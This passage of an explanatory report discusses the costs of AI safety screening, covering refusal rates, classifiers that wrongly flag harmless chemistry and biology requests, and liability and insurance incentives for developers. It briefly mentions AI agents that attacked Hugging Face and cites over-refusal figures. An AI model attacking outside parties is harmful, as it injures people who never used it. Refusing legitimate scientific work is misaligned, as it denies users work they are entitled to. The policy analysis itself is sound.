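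Screening also burdens users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a system with ten million uses a day refuses 5,000 of them. Some of those refusals are correct, but the mistaken ones affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their low-compute first check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so chemists and biologists may bear more of the burden of protection that benefits everyone.

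When prevention fails, the losses can fall on people who never used the system. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose the safeguards on the agents that attacked it. Jackson compares this with what researchers after September 11 called a security externality, in which one company's choices expose others to harm. He also warns that companies may neglect their own protection if they expect incidents to spread to them from careless companies. Suppose protection costs a company $10 million and averts $12 million of losses if its business partners protect themselves too, but only $8 million if they do not. No company then has a reason to buy it first, even though every company would gain if they all did.

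Jackson suggests that clear rules on liability and insurance could give companies better incentives. A developer that must compensate its victims has a financial reason to count their losses when it sets its safety budget. But a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent that disaster than one costing $10 billion. Insurers may not cover the rest, because they have little data on catastrophic AI incidents. Jackson thinks public backing like that for terrorism insurance could be relevant to AI. Taxpayers would then pay for the largest losses, and developers would have less reason to prevent them unless premiums rose with the danger of each system.
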